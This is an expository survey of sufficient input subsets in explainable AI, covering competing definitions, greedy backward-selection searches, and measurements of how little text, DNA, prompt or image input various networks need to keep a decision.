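# How much of an input deep networks and language models need to keep a decision

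## What it means for part of an input to be enough

A sufficient set is a part of an input that is enough, on its own, for a machine-learning model to reach the same decision as on the whole input. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and still does so when only the pixels of the muzzle keep their values, those pixels are a sufficient set for that decision. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output, use such sets as explanations. A sufficient set lists features without scoring them, unlike the better-known attribution scores, which give every feature a number for its share in the output.

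The idea goes by several names. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) used the term "PI-explanation" (short for prime implicant, a term from logic) in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used "sufficient input subset" in *What made you do this?*, and other authors prefer "sufficient reason" or "abductive explanation". These terms are not quite synonyms, and the definition affects how large the set is, so the same model on the same input can need one feature under one definition and three under another.

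Let $f$ be the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ an input with $n$ features, where a feature is any indexable piece of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a token. For a set of features $S$, the mixed input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ takes the values of the features in $S$ from $x$ and the values of all the others from another input $z$. Roughly, $S$ is sufficient if $f$ gives the same decision on the mixed input as on $x$. This definition leaves open what counts as the same decision and where $z$ comes from.

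For a classifier, the decision is usually the class with the highest score. Carter and colleagues instead define the decision as a score $f(x)$ being at least a threshold $\tau$. Keeping a score above a threshold can take less of the input than keeping the exact score, as a toy model from a doctoral thesis, Camburu (2020), *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows. The model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9, and keeping that exact score takes two words, "very" and "good". But if the score only has to be at least 0.5, either "nice" or "good" is enough by itself.

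### Three ways to fill in the rest

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort the existing methods by what happens to the features outside $S$.

The cheapest option is to set them to one fixed neutral input $b$, the baseline. $S$ has *baseline sufficiency* if

$$f(x_S; b_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Testing whether part of an input is enough takes one run of the model, with the missing values replaced by those in $b$. For $b$, Carter and colleagues use the average value of each feature in the data. Drawing each missing value at random from the data instead changed the model's output by about as much. Filling with zeros changed the predictions more, which they took as a sign that zero is not neutral. For text, a natural choice is the placeholder token that stands for a hidden word during the pre-training of some language models.

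The weakness is that the answer depends on $b$ as much as on $x$. If the model already gives the decision on $b$ alone, the empty set is sufficient, and nothing in $x$ seems to matter. Carter and colleagues' method returns no set in that case, because it is hard to say what in a particular input is responsible for a default decision.

The second option is to draw the other features at random from a distribution $D$ and to ask how often the decision survives. $S$ has *probabilistic sufficiency* at level $\delta$ if

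$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right] \ge \delta.$$

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied this for models whose inputs are bits, with every free bit a fair coin flip. (Some papers, *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* among them, write the required probability as $1-\delta$, which is worth checking before comparing numbers.)

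The choice of $D$ matters here much as the choice of $b$ did before. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) lists two common choices, independent features and the frequencies in a finite dataset. With dataset frequencies, if $x$ is in the dataset and no other member shares its values on $S$, then $x$ is the only possible draw and $S$ passes with probability 1. A few exact pixel values may well single out one photograph among thousands, and we learn little about the model from a tiny set that passes for this reason.

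The third option leaves nothing to chance. Fix a range $R$ of inputs that one is willing to consider. $S$ has *worst-case sufficiency* if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in R.$$

In the strictest version, from Shih, Choi and Darwiche, $R$ holds every possible input. Work on neural networks often restricts $R$ to a small ball around $x$, so that each free feature can move only a little. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and calls the restriction more feasible. A worst-case set has no counterexample within $R$, which is desirable in a safety-critical system. The usual criticism, repeated in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022), is that the requirement is too rigid, because a single odd completion out of millions disqualifies a set.

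Under all of these definitions, a mixed input can be unlike anything in the training data. If nine tenths of a photograph's pixels are set to average grey, for example, a classifier's output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the content of $S$. Bassan and colleagues count this as one of the two main problems with searching for sufficient sets after training (the other is the amount of computation the search takes). A set can fail even though it contains the real evidence, or pass even though a person would see nothing meaningful in it. The problem is smaller for worst-case sufficiency in a small ball, because every input considered is close to $x$, but that definition also addresses a narrower question.

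### Five bits, three answers

Let $f$ take five bits and output 1 if at least three of them are 1, and let $x = 11111$, so the output is 1. The definitions give different answers for how many bits must keep their values for the output to stay 1.

The baseline $11000$ has two 1s, so $f$ outputs 0. Keeping the third bit of $x$ makes the mixed input $11100$, which has three 1s, so $f$ outputs 1 and that one bit is enough. The fourth or fifth bit would also be enough, but the first or second would not, because the baseline already has a 1 in those positions.

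Now let the free bits be fair coin flips, and require the decision to hold with probability at least 0.85. With one bit kept, at least two of the other four must come up 1, which happens with probability 11/16, or about 0.69, so one bit is not enough. With two bits kept, at least one of the other three must come up 1. This fails only when all three are 0, so the probability is 7/8, or 0.875, and two bits are enough.

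In the worst case, where every five-bit input is allowed, two bits are not enough, because the other three could all be 0. Three bits determine the output regardless of the other two.

| Bits kept | Baseline 11000 | Probability with random bits | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | 1/2 | fails |
| 1 | holds if the bit is the 3rd, 4th or 5th | 11/16 | fails |
| 2 | holds if at least one is the 3rd, 4th or 5th | 7/8 | fails |
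| 3 | holds | 1 | holds |

For the same function and input, the answer is therefore one, two or three bits, depending on what counts as enough. The first two answers also change with their settings. A baseline of $00000$ raises the first from one bit to three, and a baseline of $11100$ lowers it to zero. The second is three bits if the required probability is 0.9 and one bit if it is 0.6.

### Which sizes must come in order

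If $S$ keeps the decision for every input in $R$, then it keeps it for a baseline in $R$, and with probability 1 for random draws from $R$. Under these conditions, a worst-case sufficient set also passes the other two tests, so the smallest set under either of them is never larger than the smallest worst-case set. It can be smaller. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a running example of a decision tree in which two features together guarantee the decision for a certain input, and one of the two alone preserves it in 15 of the 16 ways to fill in the rest.

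Without the proviso about $R$, the order can reverse. Suppose the five features are real numbers and the model outputs 1 when their sum is at least 2.5, which agrees with the earlier rule on bits. At $x = (1,1,1,1,1)$, let each free feature move by at most 0.1, so that the allowed inputs form a small ball around $x$. The sum cannot fall below 4.5, so the empty set is sufficient in the worst case. With a baseline of zeros, which lies far outside the ball, three features must still be kept. A small worst-case set from a small ball is therefore not evidence that the model would keep its decision with as few features if the rest were removed.

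The smallest sufficient set under a baseline can be larger or smaller than the smallest set under the probabilistic definition. In the five-bit example, with a required probability of 0.85, the smallest set has two bits under random draws, one under the baseline $11000$, and three under the baseline $00000$. Within the probabilistic definition, raising $\delta$ can never make the smallest set smaller, because any set that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one.

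### Irreducible sets and smallest sets

Everything above concerns the *smallest* sufficient set, which has the fewest features possible for that input. Most methods instead find an *irreducible* set, a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. The literature calls the smallest set cardinality-minimal and an irreducible set subset-minimal.

Every smallest sufficient set is irreducible, but an irreducible set need not be the smallest. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this in *Unifying Formal Explanations* with the function "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$" at the input $111$. In the worst case, $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are both sufficient, and $\{2,3\}$ is irreducible because neither feature can be removed, even though it is twice the size of $\{1\}$. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If "both $x_2$ and $x_3$" becomes "all of $x_2$ to $x_n$", the two irreducible sets have 1 and $n-1$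 features.

The irreducible set that a search returns can depend on the arbitrary order in which it tries the features. If a search starts with all three features and drops each in turn when the rest still suffice, it ends at $\{2,3\}$ if it tries feature 1 first and at $\{1\}$ if it tries feature 2 first. Carter and colleagues use a less arbitrary order, backward selection, which always drops the feature whose removal lowers the score least, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest set either. An irreducible set therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set.

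The ordering in the last few paragraphs therefore does not carry over to irreducible sets. In the same function, a search with the baseline $000$ may stop at $\{2,3\}$, while a worst-case search on the same input finds $\{1\}$. For this reason alone, two published averages can be in the reverse of the expected order.

An irreducible set is usually not unique either. In the five-bit example, any three bits form an irreducible worst-case set, so there are ten such sets. The same majority rule on 21 bits has 352,716 of them, each with 11 bits. A set described as *the* features behind a decision is therefore often only one of very many that would qualify.

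Even checking that a set is irreducible can be difficult. For worst-case sufficiency, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Probabilistic sufficiency lacks this property. Under the majority rule with $x = 11100$ and a required probability of 0.85, keeping the first two bits gives 7/8, which passes. Also keeping the fourth bit, which is 0 and therefore evidence against the decision, lowers the probability to 3/4, which fails.

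Arenas and colleagues give a more troublesome case, a decision tree on three bits that outputs 1 unless exactly two bits are 1. At the input $111$, with a required probability of 5/8, the full set of bits passes, and dropping any one bit lowers the probability to 1/2, which is too low. The full set therefore looks irreducible, even though the empty set also passes, since five of the eight possible inputs give 1. Baseline sufficiency has the same defect, as this tree shows with the baseline $000$. For probabilistic sets, they show that this problem disappears in monotone models, where changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive decision negative.

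Izza and colleagues found in their experiments that sets that pass the one-at-a-time test are nearly always irreducible in the full sense. They tested decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision graphs, so the result is only weak evidence that the same holds for deep networks. Carter and colleagues did find local dips in the score along the path of removals, which is why their search continues past the first point where the decision fails.

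### Why size matters

The size of a sufficient set matters because people get little from a long explanation, and because the computation needed to find the set grows steeply with its size. The first reason is mostly an assumption in this literature, though a sensible one. Izza and colleagues warn that explanations may exceed the cognitive limits of the people who have to use them, and a list of 40,000 pixels would explain very little. As for the second, the direct way to find a smallest set is to test every single feature, then every pair, and so on up to the size $k$ at which one passes, and the number of sets of $k$ features out of $n$ grows roughly as $n^k$. A review of 100 words has 161,700 sets of three words, which is a manageable number of model runs under baseline sufficiency, but about 17 trillion sets of ten.

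## Finding sufficient sets by backward selection, and their size in text and DNA

A 100-word review has too many ten-word subsets to test them all, so measurements on deep networks usually use a greedy search, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reverses it. The sufficient input subsets method of Carter and colleagues, for example, works this way. It can be used on any architecture because it needs only the model's score for each input submitted.

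### The sweep and the rebuild

Let $f(S)$ be the model's score when the features in $S$ keep their values and every other feature is set to its average in the data. For text, the average is over embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. The decision holds when $f(S) \ge \tau$.

1. Start with all $n$ features. Mask each one in turn, note the score without it, and permanently mask the feature whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat with the features that remain until none are left, and write down the order in which they went.
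2. Start again from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, the last one removed coming back first, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the first sufficient set.
3. Mask that set for good and run steps 1 and 2 on the other features. This gives another sufficient set, which has no feature in common with the first.
4. Stop when the features that remain no longer reach $\tau$ together.

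Choosing which of $m$ features to drop takes $m$ runs of the model, so a full sweep over $n$ features takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ runs. For a 100-word review, that is 5,050 runs, regardless of the final set's size. The runs within a step are independent, so a graphics processor can batch them, leaving about $n$ sequential steps. Finding $k$ sets takes at most $k$ times as many runs.

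Carter and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that removing any single feature from a returned set drops the score below $\tau$. When the sweep had exactly that set left, it next removed the feature whose removal left the score highest. That score must have been below $\tau$, since otherwise the rebuild would have stopped one feature earlier, so removing any other feature would also have put the score below $\tau$. By the same proposition, the returned set is the smallest sufficient one among those the sweep considered, but for 100 features these are about 5,000 sets out of roughly $10^{30}$. It might also be possible to remove two features together and stay at or above $\tau$, even though neither can be removed alone.

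By Proposition 2, masking all the returned sets together destroys the decision. If masking more features can never raise the score, every other sufficient set must share at least one feature with the returned sets. This overlap is not guaranteed in real networks, because masking features that count against the decision raises the score.

This is also why the sweep has to continue until no features are left. Suppose feature $c$ carries the evidence, and features $a$ and $b$ cancel each other out. The score is 0.75 if $c$ is present with both or neither of them, 0.6 if $c$ is present with only one, and 0 without $c$. With a threshold of 0.7, the best first removal lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.6, and a search that stopped there would return all three features. The next removal leaves only $c$ and brings the score back to 0.75.

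Carter and colleagues found the same thing in a real network, a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST. For one image of a 9, with a threshold of 0.7, the probability of "9" fell below the threshold during the sweep and later recovered. Stopping at the first drop would have given a set that scores 0.700. The full sweep gave a smaller set that scores 0.704, and its pixels form a more recognisable pattern.

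### How the search overshoots

A full sweep can still miss the smallest sufficient set. Consider a toy example with six features, where the score is the larger of two numbers. The first is 0.8 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and 0 otherwise. The second is 0.3 times the number of features present among 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the threshold is 0.8, the smallest sufficient set is features 1 and 2, because together they score 0.8 and no single feature scores more than 0.3.

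With everything present the score is 1.2, from features 3 to 6. Removing feature 1 costs nothing, because those four still hold the score up, whereas removing any of the four would lower it to 0.9. So feature 1 goes first. Feature 2 is now useless and goes next. If ties go in numerical order, the sweep continues like this:

| Features left | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.2 |
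| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.2 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.9 |
| 5, 6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.3 |

The rebuild restores features 6, 5 and 4, in that order, and stops with three features at a score of 0.9. Building the set from nothing by always adding the most helpful feature would do no better, since neither feature 1 nor feature 2 raises the score by itself. The excess can also be much larger than one feature. If a hundred features worth 0.01 each replaced the last four, the first set returned would have 80 features, although features 1 and 2 would still suffice.

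In this example, the second round finds the special pair. With features 4, 5 and 6 masked, features 1, 2 and 3 still score 0.8, and the method returns 1 and 2 as its next set. This is partly luck, because if the special pair were features 1 and 6, masking the first set would remove feature 6 and the method would end without finding the pair.

Carter and colleagues show that the search finds the smallest set when the score rises with a weighted sum of the features, in which case it keeps the features that contribute most. They also consider scores that are the maximum over separate groups of features, where each group scores at least $\tau$ but falls below it if any member is removed. The search then returns every group, but in order of score rather than size, so a group of fifty features can come before a group of two. Deep networks are not expected to be as simple as either case.

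A greedy search gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set, so its result is informative mainly when it is small. If the search returns four words, a sufficient set of four words exists, and anyone can confirm it with a single run of the model. If it returns 80 features, the smallest set might have 80 features or two. Greedy measurements can therefore support the claim that networks tend to have small sufficient sets much better than they can refute it.

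More recent work on language models has the same limitation. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies the least-loss rule to the tokens of a model's written reasoning and describes it as a "myopic approximation" with no guarantee of the best subset. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) removes whole reasoning steps. For $T$ steps, its greedy search needs at most on the order of $T^2$ checks, while an exact search needs $2^T$. The result is minimal only in the sense that no single remaining step can be removed.

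### Beer reviews

For their main test on text, Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that dominated language processing before transformers, on 70,000 beer reviews. The network predicts the reviewer's rating of the beer's aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the search on held-out reviews with a strong prediction, meaning at least 0.85 or at most 0.45. They repeated this with two more networks, which predict the ratings for appearance and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

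For comparison, they rebuilt the sets the same way but restored the words in three other orders. The first ranks words by the effect of masking each one alone in the full text. The second comes from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the input. The third comes from integrated gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Every resulting set passes the same threshold, so the methods differ only in the order. The table gives the median share of the text that a set contains, with the maximum in brackets.

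| Order of the words | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% (17.3%) | 2.6% (10.6%) | 2.4% (13.7%) |
| Masking each word once | 5.1% (18.3%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 2.8% (11.8%) |
| LIME | 7.2% (84.0%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.0% (57.0%) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% (89.7%) | 3.7% (89.3%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

For aroma, the median sufficient set was 3.9% of the review's words, which would be about six words in a 150-word review. Most reviews contained only one or two disjoint sufficient sets. As backward selection removed words, the output changed little until only a few were left, and then fell steeply.

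The lower rows of the table show the upper-bound problem in real data. Measured with integrated gradients alone, some aroma decisions would appear to need nearly 90% of the text, but no set from backward selection was larger than 17.3%. In the palate column, however, the maximum for backward selection is 13.7%, against 11.8% for ranking by single words, which takes much less computation. If both figures cover the same reviews, then ranking by single words found a smaller set than backward selection did for at least one review.

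The sets often contain the words one would guess. In the test reviews, "beautiful" alone was enough for a positive appearance rating 376 times, and "watery" alone was enough for a negative palate rating 302 times. A positive aroma rating took more words, such as "smell amazing wonderful" or, in one review, the seven words "oak vanilla chocolate cinnamon vanilla oak love". In some of the reviews, people had marked the sentences about each aspect, but these sentences often failed to preserve the network's decision when everything else was masked. In one case the predicted aroma rating fell by 0.30 from 0.93.

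These sizes depend on the network as well as the beer reviews. Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the aroma ratings, and it was almost as accurate as the LSTM (its predictions correlated with the true ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.76). It tended to rely on single words and pairs, including general praise like "delicious", while the LSTM responded to combinations of several words. A set that was sufficient for one network was typically not sufficient for the other. The sizes probably also depend on the selection of strong predictions. The medians exclude a review that scores 0.6, for example, which may not yield an equally short set.

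### Does masking distort the result?

The worry about inputs unlike the training data clearly applies when 96% of the words in a review are masked. Carter and colleagues address this worry by comparing average and random fillers. They picked a random word in a random training review, replaced it with either the average embedding or another word drawn according to its frequency, and recorded the change in predicted aroma. They did this 10,000 times. The mean change was $-0.00070$ with the average embedding and $-0.00074$ with a random word, with standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.018. Using a zero vector or the padding token, or deleting the word, changed the output more.

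The test supports using the average vector rather than the other fillers, but it only partly answers the objection. It replaces one word in an otherwise intact review, whereas a sufficient set has to preserve the decision when nearly all the words are replaced at once. A random word also tends to have very little effect (the typical word outside a sufficient set shifts the aroma score by about 0.00002), so most of the 10,000 trials compare two ways of replacing a word the network hardly uses. A closer test would measure probabilistic sufficiency by keeping the sufficient set, replacing all the other words with random ones, and counting how often the decision stays the same.

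### DNA binding

The masking problem is milder in DNA, because there is a standard code for a base that a sequencing machine could not identify: equal weights of 0.25 for A, C, G and T. Carter and colleagues masked bases this way in 422 convolutional networks, each for a different dataset on transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes. Each network takes a sequence of 101 bases and predicts whether the protein binds to it. The threshold for each network was the 90th percentile of its predictions on test sequences, so the search again covered only strong predictions.

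Most DNA sequences had only one sufficient set. Carter and colleagues plot the median lengths of the sets without stating them, so they cannot be compared exactly with the 3.9% for aroma, but the sets were significantly shorter than those from integrated gradients. They also compared the sets with the JASPAR database, which records the short patterns, or motifs, to which many of these proteins bind. The sets from backward selection were closer to the recorded motifs than those from every other method they tried.

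Both the biology and the design of the networks would lead one to expect small sets here. Each network has 128 filters that scan 24 bases at a time, and it passes on only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the sequence, so it can ignore most of the input. The DNA result is good evidence that the search recovers a short pattern when the decision depends on one, but weaker evidence about networks that combine information from the whole input.

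### Questions reduced to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had found even shorter texts with a similar method called input reduction. They delete words instead of masking them, choosing from those that matter least to the model's confidence in its original answer. To save computation, they estimate the importance of all words from the gradient in one pass through the network. The search stops when any further deletion would change the answer, so it can miss a shorter text that a full sweep would find by deleting more words until the original answer returned. To compensate, they use beam search, following up to five candidate reductions in parallel and keeping the shortest.

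They tried this on three tasks, using the best-known datasets of the time. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The original texts are short, five to 14 words in the examples Feng and colleagues print. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrinks to "did", and the model still gives the right answer, while its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

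| Task | Text reduced | Mean words left | Mean words left after fine-tuning | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | question | 2.27 | 4.97 | 81 | 32 |
| SNLI | hypothesis | 1.50 | 2.20 | 55 to 76 | 28 to 61 |
| VQA | question | 2.30 | 2.87 | 76 | 41 |

The human scores are from crowd workers who did the same tasks (for SNLI, the range covers the three possible labels). They did much worse on the reduced texts in every case except the neutral SNLI pairs, and they had almost no preference between a reduced text and one of equal length with words deleted at random. So these sets are sufficient for the model, but a person would not accept them as evidence. In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gives the practice locations of both teams. "Broncos" is the first word removed. Nobody could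 answer the question after that, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9 while several more words are removed.

These numbers count only the part of the input that Feng and colleagues reduced. The SQuAD model still receives the entire paragraph when the question is cut to "did", and the VQA model still receives the picture. A sufficient set in the sense used for the beer reviews would also have to include whatever the model needs from the paragraph or picture. Feng and colleagues report similar results on two tasks with a single text as input, sentiment analysis and quiz questions. Another known reason for the short sets in SNLI is that people left accidental clues in the hypotheses they wrote, so a model can learn the task to some extent without the premise.

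Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because models are trained to be certain on real examples but never to be unsure about fragments. To test this, they fine-tuned the models to give less certain answers on reduced texts while still training them on normal ones. Accuracy on normal texts stayed practically the same (on SQuAD it went from 77.4 to 78.0), but the reduced texts grew longer on all three tasks and more than doubled in length on SQuAD. One SQuAD question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?". Human scores on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 32 to 52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such effect. The size of a sufficient set is therefore not fixed by the task or by the model's accuracy, since a change in training can double it without lowering accuracy.

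However, *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) found that these short inputs still appeared when the random seed, architecture, pre-training and domain of the training data varied. The inputs also transferred between domains, where they worked much better than other queries of similar length. Penalising overconfidence on them improved neither generalisation nor resistance to adversarial inputs. Feng and colleagues had also found that reduced SNLI hypotheses from one network triggered the same answer in a different network 81.3% of the time. In the beer reviews, by contrast, sets rarely transferred. One likely reason is that keeping the top answer out of three is easier than keeping a score above 0.85.

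### Pre-trained models and newer transformers

In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on sufficient sets, which they extracted with the method of Carter and colleagues. They trained six models, two each for searching code, summarising code and detecting duplicate bug reports. These performed within about 10% of models trained on the full data, although the fragments look useless to a person. For example, the search query "Read a text file line by line" shrinks to "red" and "lin". Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment on eight standard language tasks with GPT, BERT and XLNet, three early pre-trained transformers. XLNet scored three to five points lower with sufficient sets than with ordinary training in which 15% of the text is masked (for example, 0.86 against 0.90 on MNLI, a relative of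 SNLI that draws on several genres of text).

The retraining result is limited evidence about the size of sufficient sets, because Li and colleagues give no average size for theirs. Retraining also tests whether a new model can learn from the fragments, not whether the old model keeps its decision on them. A search that uses the model's own output to choose fragments may leave traces of the answer in its choices, and a new model could learn to detect these. When Li and colleagues instead masked 80% of the text at random, XLNet did as well as or better than it did with sufficient sets on all eight tasks, so the result depends little on which fragments the search kept.

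Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, come closest to repeating this work on recent models. They took one 1,749-character prompt, which uses worked examples to teach a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas, and deleted as much of it as they could. They used delta debugging, a search method from software testing. It cuts the text into pieces and checks whether one piece is enough, or whether the text still works without one of the pieces. If neither is true, it cuts the text into smaller pieces, and it stops when no single remaining unit can be deleted. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two separate test inquiries, and did so again when asked a second time.

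Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average. Llama 3.3 70B needed 223 characters, or about 29 tokens, while Mistral Small 24B needed 1,077 characters at the same setting. Larger models generally needed less of the prompt, by 4.3 percentage points per ten billion parameters, but this trend is based on six models, and Mistral Small needed more than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

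The average of 35% left is far more than the 3.9% of a beer review, but this does not show that newer models need more of their input. The prompt is a set of instructions that has to work for two inquiries at once, and the output is a structured text instead of a single rating. The 35% is also an upper bound from a greedy search, so much smaller sets may exist. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the strongest of today.

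Alfageeh and colleagues also gave each shortened prompt to the other five models. At the lower randomness setting, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, and those 22 had an average accuracy of 78.1%. The shortest prompts transferred worst. The 29 tokens that were enough for Llama 3.3 70B gave an average accuracy of about 49% on other models, and a prompt of about 63 tokens from Qwen 2.5 32B did not work on any other model. The 90 tokens that Gemma 2 9B needed worked on all five others, with an average accuracy of 96.7%.

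## How many pixels image classifiers need

Photographs have far more features than reviews or DNA sequences. The Inception v3 network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 features, so a full sweep of backward selection on one image would take about four billion runs of the network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced a faster search and used it for the first large measurement of sufficient sets in image classifiers.

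### Replacing trial removals with a gradient

Let $M$ be a mask with one entry per pixel, 0 to keep the pixel and 1 to mask it. The masked image is $x \odot (1 - M)$, where $x$ is the original image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The masked image's score is the network's confidence in the class it predicted for the original image. Masked pixels become 0, which is the average colour after the usual normalisation.

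One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the score with respect to every entry of $M$, which estimates how masking each pixel would change the score. The search masks the 100 pixels with the highest gradients, since masking these should lower the score least, then computes a new gradient and repeats until every pixel is masked. It then restores the blocks of 100 in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. For Inception v3, each image takes about 900 gradient computations, and a batch of 32 images takes a minute or two.

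The shortcut makes the upper bound looser. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it may misjudge the effect of masking a pixel completely. Removing 100 pixels together may also change the decision even if removing any one of them would not. The set grows by 100 pixels at a time, so some of the last 100 may be unnecessary. The network's score on the final set confirms that the set is sufficient, but a smaller subset might be sufficient too.

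### From 25 pixels to 8,000

Carter and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as ship and bird. Each photograph has only 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 features, so the original sweep was still practical. They ran it on three convolutional networks, using the test images that each network classified with at least 99% confidence, and each set of pixels had to keep the confidence at 99%.

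| Network | Images | Mean size | Mean size after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7,829 | 2.36% (24 pixels) | 2.94% (30 pixels) |
| ResNet18 | 8,596 | 2.53% (26 pixels) | 3.54% (36 pixels) |
| VGG16 | 9,048 | 2.18% (22 pixels) | 8.26% (85 pixels) |

The size of the pixel sets depends on what "99% confidence" means, as the last column shows. Neural networks are often overconfident, and calibration rescales their scores so that the stated confidence better matches the share of correct answers. This never changes the top-ranked class, but it makes 99% harder to reach. The sets grew for all three networks after calibration, although the VGG16 figure covers only the 23 images that still reached 99%.

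For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they used the gradient search on a pre-trained Inception v3 and lowered the threshold to 90%. The mean sufficient set was 9.14% of the image, or about 8,170 pixels. That is roughly four times the share found on CIFAR-10 but more than 300 times the number of pixels. The threshold, search method and number of classes also changed, so resolution isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

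The share of pixels needed also varies widely between classes around the ImageNet average of 9%. For images that the network classified as "bearskin" (the tall fur hat), the mean was 1.1%, or about 980 pixels. For "English foxhound" it was 40%, or nearly 36,000 pixels.

Many of the sufficient sets for ImageNet images lie along the edges of the picture. In a photograph of a pizza, the set mostly follows the rim of the plate and the table behind it, and in one of a traffic light it consists of pixels in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their checks on CIFAR-10 give some reason for caution, because the sets' location there depended on how the search was done. The sets for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge until the researchers broke ties between equally dispensable pixels at random, which moved the sets towards the centre. The gradient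 search produced sets concentrated at the edges. An image has many sufficient sets, so the location of the one a search returns is weak evidence about which part of the picture matters most.

### Of little use to people or other networks

Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier makes a confident decision from part of an image that contains nothing meaningful to a person. To check whether people could recognise what was left, they asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from which backward selection had removed pixels. With 5% of the pixels left, people were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% on whole images. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. The small advantage over guessing at 5% may come from colour, since a few blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

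By contrast, the networks accurately classified the 5% subsets from their own sweeps. ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on these, compared with 95.2% on whole images, and all three networks were slightly more confident on the subsets than on the originals.

Other networks did little better than people. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained the same way from different random weights, had an accuracy of 25.8%. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. If the remaining pixels held the obvious evidence for the class, the second ResNet18 should have been able to use it. The pixels are sufficient for one particular trained network, so their number is little guide to how much of the picture the task requires.

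### The objection from strange inputs

The worry about inputs unlike the training data applies here too, since 95% of the pixels are set to one colour. The search adds to this worry because it selects pixels that keep the score high. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, and some may produce a high score by accident, much as carefully chosen noise can make a classifier give a wrong answer. When Carter and colleagues instead kept a random 5% of the pixels, the accuracy of all three networks fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

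To answer the objection, they trained new networks from scratch on only the 5% subsets of the training images, then tested them on the 5% subsets of the test images. Masked images are the normal input for such a network, so the objection does not apply to it. A ResNet18 trained and tested this way was 94.96% accurate, compared with 95.17% for training and testing on whole images and 51.27% for random 5% subsets.

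This result shows that the selected subsets contain a pattern that goes with the class and carries over to new images, so the original network's confidence was not just an odd reaction to a grey picture. It doesn't show where the pattern comes from. The selection itself may reveal the class, as with the fragments on which Li and colleagues retrained their models. A network that had processed each whole image, including the test images, guided the choice of pixels, so the search might, for example, have kept one arrangement of pixels for ships and another for birds.

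Carter and colleagues also trained each architecture on pixel subsets from the other two, and the results suggest that the choice of pixels partly reveals the answer. All figures in the table are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Input for training and testing | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| 5% chosen with ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
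| 5% chosen with ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| 5% chosen with VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

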